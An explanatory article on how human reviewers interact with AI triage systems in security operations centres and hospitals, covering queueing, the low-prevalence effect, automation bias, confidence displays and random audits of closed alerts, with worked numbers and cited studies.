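Too many false alarms can harm both the patients the software is meant to help and everyone behind them in the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radiologist who takes 30 minutes per brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. Software moves scans with a suspected blocked artery to the front, but no software checks for a type of bleeding that is also urgent. Patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blockage. At that setting, the software added less than about 15 minutes to the wait for patients with bleeding. With more false alarms, patients with blocked arteries saved less time, and the added wait for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

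An underconfident model can also cause missed attacks. If it makes the system defer 2,500 alerts a day to people who can read only 2,000, the 500 with the lowest scores go unread, and some of those may be attacks that were scored too low.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that the best policy for adjusting a system's threshold defers fewer cases when the backlog grows and more when the model becomes less reliable. The backlog can grow and reliability can fall in the same week, for example when a new kind of attack sets off many alerts. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can keep errors acceptable without letting the queue grow endlessly. The policy also requires knowing the model's current reliability. A SOC sees its backlog immediately but may not learn for months that the model has become less reliable, so in practice it will tend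 to respond only to the backlog and defer less.

Individual reviewers have a similar incentive. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an AI draft is worth checking only if its chance of containing an error is above

θ / (κ*K*),

where θ is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. In one of their examples, making risky drafts more common raised this cut-off from 10.6% to 32.9%, because the extra checking lengthened the queue and made each minute of review more costly. Reviewers would then skip more drafts in the very period when more of them contained errors, even if they were making the best use of their time. Both papers describe mathematical models, not observations of real reviewers.

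### Harder cases and rarer attacks

The cases that reach reviewers are usually harder than average, because the model has already dealt with the easy ones. A SOC that measures its analysts' speed on ordinary alerts will overestimate how many deferred alerts they can handle. If the 1,800 deferred alerts take 5% longer than ordinary ones, utilisation is 0.945 and the simplest queueing model gives an average of 17 alerts waiting or under review, instead of 9. If they take 12% longer, the analysts can't keep up.

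Accuracy falls for the same reason. Suppose analysts recognise 95% of obvious attacks and 60% of subtle ones. On a mix of 70 obvious and 30 subtle attacks, they catch 84.5%. If software blocks the obvious attacks, the analysts see only the subtle ones and catch 60% of them.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this in visual search, by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

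*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so published results may overstate the effect, and few studies tested target rates below 1%.

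The effect also appears with emails. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people processed 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were 30 undergraduates, according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), and 300 emails at 1% contain only three attacks.

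Sawyer and Hancock warn that when automation makes attacks rarer, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. Triage can have the opposite effect, because it mostly removes harmless cases. If the SOC's model closes 8,200 alerts, including only five attacks, the 1,800 that analysts read contain 95 attacks, or about 5%, compared with 1% in the unsorted queue. Good triage should make analysts more alert, but an underconfident model dilutes their queue with harmless cases.

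Planting known targets among the real cases can also help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told them afterwards where each target was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images. But a later experiment in the paper suggests that the benefit depends on how closely the planted targets resemble the real ones, so a SOC would need to plant many kinds of attack. The planted alerts also take time. Adding 100 a day to the SOC's 1,800 would raise utilisation to 0.95 and the average number in the system from 9 to 19.

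### What people do with confident advice

Reviewers often see the model's verdict before they decide. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

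| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, where software may be wrong less often and doctors may have learned its weaknesses.

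A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from an LLM's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

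If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. Doctors who ignored GPT-4o might also have scored below 84.9%.

Some experts have the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists mostly kept their own judgement. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The AI's advice corrected 139 mistakes and caused 82, a small net gain. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice may protect people from the AI's errors, but it also seems to keep them from benefiting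 much when the AI is right.

Experience with a flawed system may not be enough to correct this. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

The evidence on security analysts comes mostly from their own accounts. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. As they delegate more to LLMs, they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks by relying on the models too much. Most did not want LLMs to make core decisions such as detecting attacks. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. The posters mostly described using LLMs to support their own decisions, rarely let them act alone, and complained about the time spent checking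 the output. Neither study measured how often analysts accept a wrong verdict.

An analyst who reads only the model's account of an incident may also lack the information needed to disagree with it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by LLMs often left out critical details or contained errors.

### Whether to show the score

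Showing reviewers the model's confidence might help them decide when to trust its advice, but the results so far are mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites other research in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but was not enough to improve the decisions that people and the system made together.

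People seem to take an AI's confidence score at face value. *Learning to Trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which people trusted high-confidence predictions and rejected low-confidence ones. This helps only if the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In an experiment with about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right or wrong made less difference (5.8 and 5.7).

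Telling people the system's overall accuracy may not be enough either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing answers from an AI that the researchers described as about 76% accurate. If that figure held for the test questions, participants would have done much better by copying the AI every time. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. Those who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

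People tend to distort probabilities, so even a calibrated number can mislead them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* adjusts calibrated scores for this distortion using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, and reports better decisions. In triage, an analyst may see "98% benign" as a reason to close an alert, even though a 2% risk is 20 times the SOC's limit. Showing the probability of danger next to that limit may be clearer.

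Chowdhury and Tanvir report that badly aligned confidence displays increase missed attacks, but they tested this on simulated analysts, not people. The simulated analysts escalate an alert if its raw danger score is at least 0.5 when they see no confidence score, and at least 0.7 when they see an uncalibrated one. Raising the cut-off cannot reduce misses, so the result follows from the assumed cut-offs.

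### How much a reviewer can repair

Human review limits only some of the damage from miscalibration. An analyst can close a harmless alert that the model marked malicious, but can't undo a mistaken release because no analyst sees the alert.

Suppose 100 attacks arrive in a day and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they read. If the model releases five, analysts catch about 85 of the other 95. If overconfidence makes the model release 20, analysts catch only 72, and even perfect analysts would miss those 20 because they never read them.

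A hospital might instead have a clinician check every case. Suppose the model wrongly calls 20 of 100 seriously ill patients non-urgent, and the clinician would recognise 90 of the 100 without the model's advice. Suppose also that a wrong verdict lowers the clinician's success rate to 45%, about the figure for the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The clinician will then recognise 72 of the 80 patients the model got right and nine of the 20 it got wrong, or 81 in total. Review still catches nine patients whom the model would have left to wait, but it helps less than the clinician's unaided accuracy suggests.

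### Closed alerts have no labels

Analysts seldom look at closed alerts, so a correction that the SOC fits to its own records is based only on cases that people saw. If the model gives a new kind of attack a danger score of 0.02%, the system closes every such alert, and the score never gets corrected.

The records become misleading if the SOC counts every closed alert as harmless. Suppose the system closes 8,200 alerts, 20 of which are attacks. The true danger rate among them is 0.24%, but the recorded rate is zero, and the recorded base rate is 0.8% instead of 1%. A correction based on these records will lower the danger scores, so the system will close more alerts the next month, including more attacks. The SOC will record those attacks as harmless too, and each round can make the model more overconfident while the measured error rate stays at zero.

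People discover some missed attacks later, when stolen data appears online or a customer complains. These reports are valuable, but they arrive late and leave out attacks nobody noticed.

### Random audits

The random checks of closed alerts that keep an error bound valid can also supply the missing labels. If the SOC audits 150 of the day's 8,200 closures, each audited alert represents about 55 closures (8,200 / 150), so an attack in the sample counts as about 55 missed attacks. When the SOC recalibrates, it should give each audited closure a weight of 55 and each alert that the system sent to review a weight of 1. In isotonic regression, for example, the squared errors are multiplied by these weights. The weights matter most when analysts also read some low-scoring alerts for other reasons, such as a rule about critical servers. Without weights, those alerts could dominate the correction,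 even though they may be much riskier than the ones the system closed.

In 20 days, the SOC would audit 3,000 closures. If 20 of each day's closures are attacks, the sample should contain about seven of them, and the chance that it contains none is below 0.1%. Audits can therefore detect a serious failure fairly quickly, but they give only a rough estimate of its size. Finding seven attacks would suggest about 380 missed attacks over the 20 days, with a 95% interval from roughly 150 to 800.

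Showing that a system is safe takes more work. To conclude with 95% confidence that the danger rate is below 0.1%, the SOC would need about 3,000 audits that find no attacks. These would cost 150,000, as much as three missed attacks. Even if the true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of finding no attacks in 3,000 audited closures would be only 22%, so the SOC would usually have to audit thousands more.

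The analysts who handle alerts also do the audits, so auditing 150 closures a day raises their utilisation from 0.90 to 0.975, as the 150 unnecessary deferrals did. A SOC can avoid most of the delay by giving audits the lowest priority, because it doesn't matter much whether an audit happens today or next week. In the simplest model, the wait for other alerts would then rise by only about 8%. But the SOC must eventually complete every audit in the sample. If it drops audits in busy weeks, it will lose evidence from the periods when attacks may be most common.

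Auditing more of the closures near the threshold can find mistakes faster, as long as the SOC adjusts the weights. If it audits one in ten of those closures and one in 200 of the rest, the weights are 10 and 200. It should never stop auditing the rest, because an attack that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence will be far from the threshold.

Auditors are also looking for very rare targets, so they are likely to miss some. If they recognise only 70% of the attacks in the sample, as in Wolfe's experiment at 1% prevalence, the SOC needs about 4,300 clean audits instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. The SOC can estimate the auditors' success rate by planting known attacks among the audited alerts, which should also make them more likely to spot real ones. Auditors should not see the model's verdict until they have recorded their own. The model has labelled every alert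 in the sample "benign", so its verdict is wrong for any attack among them, and in the experiments above, wrong advice led many experts to the wrong answer.
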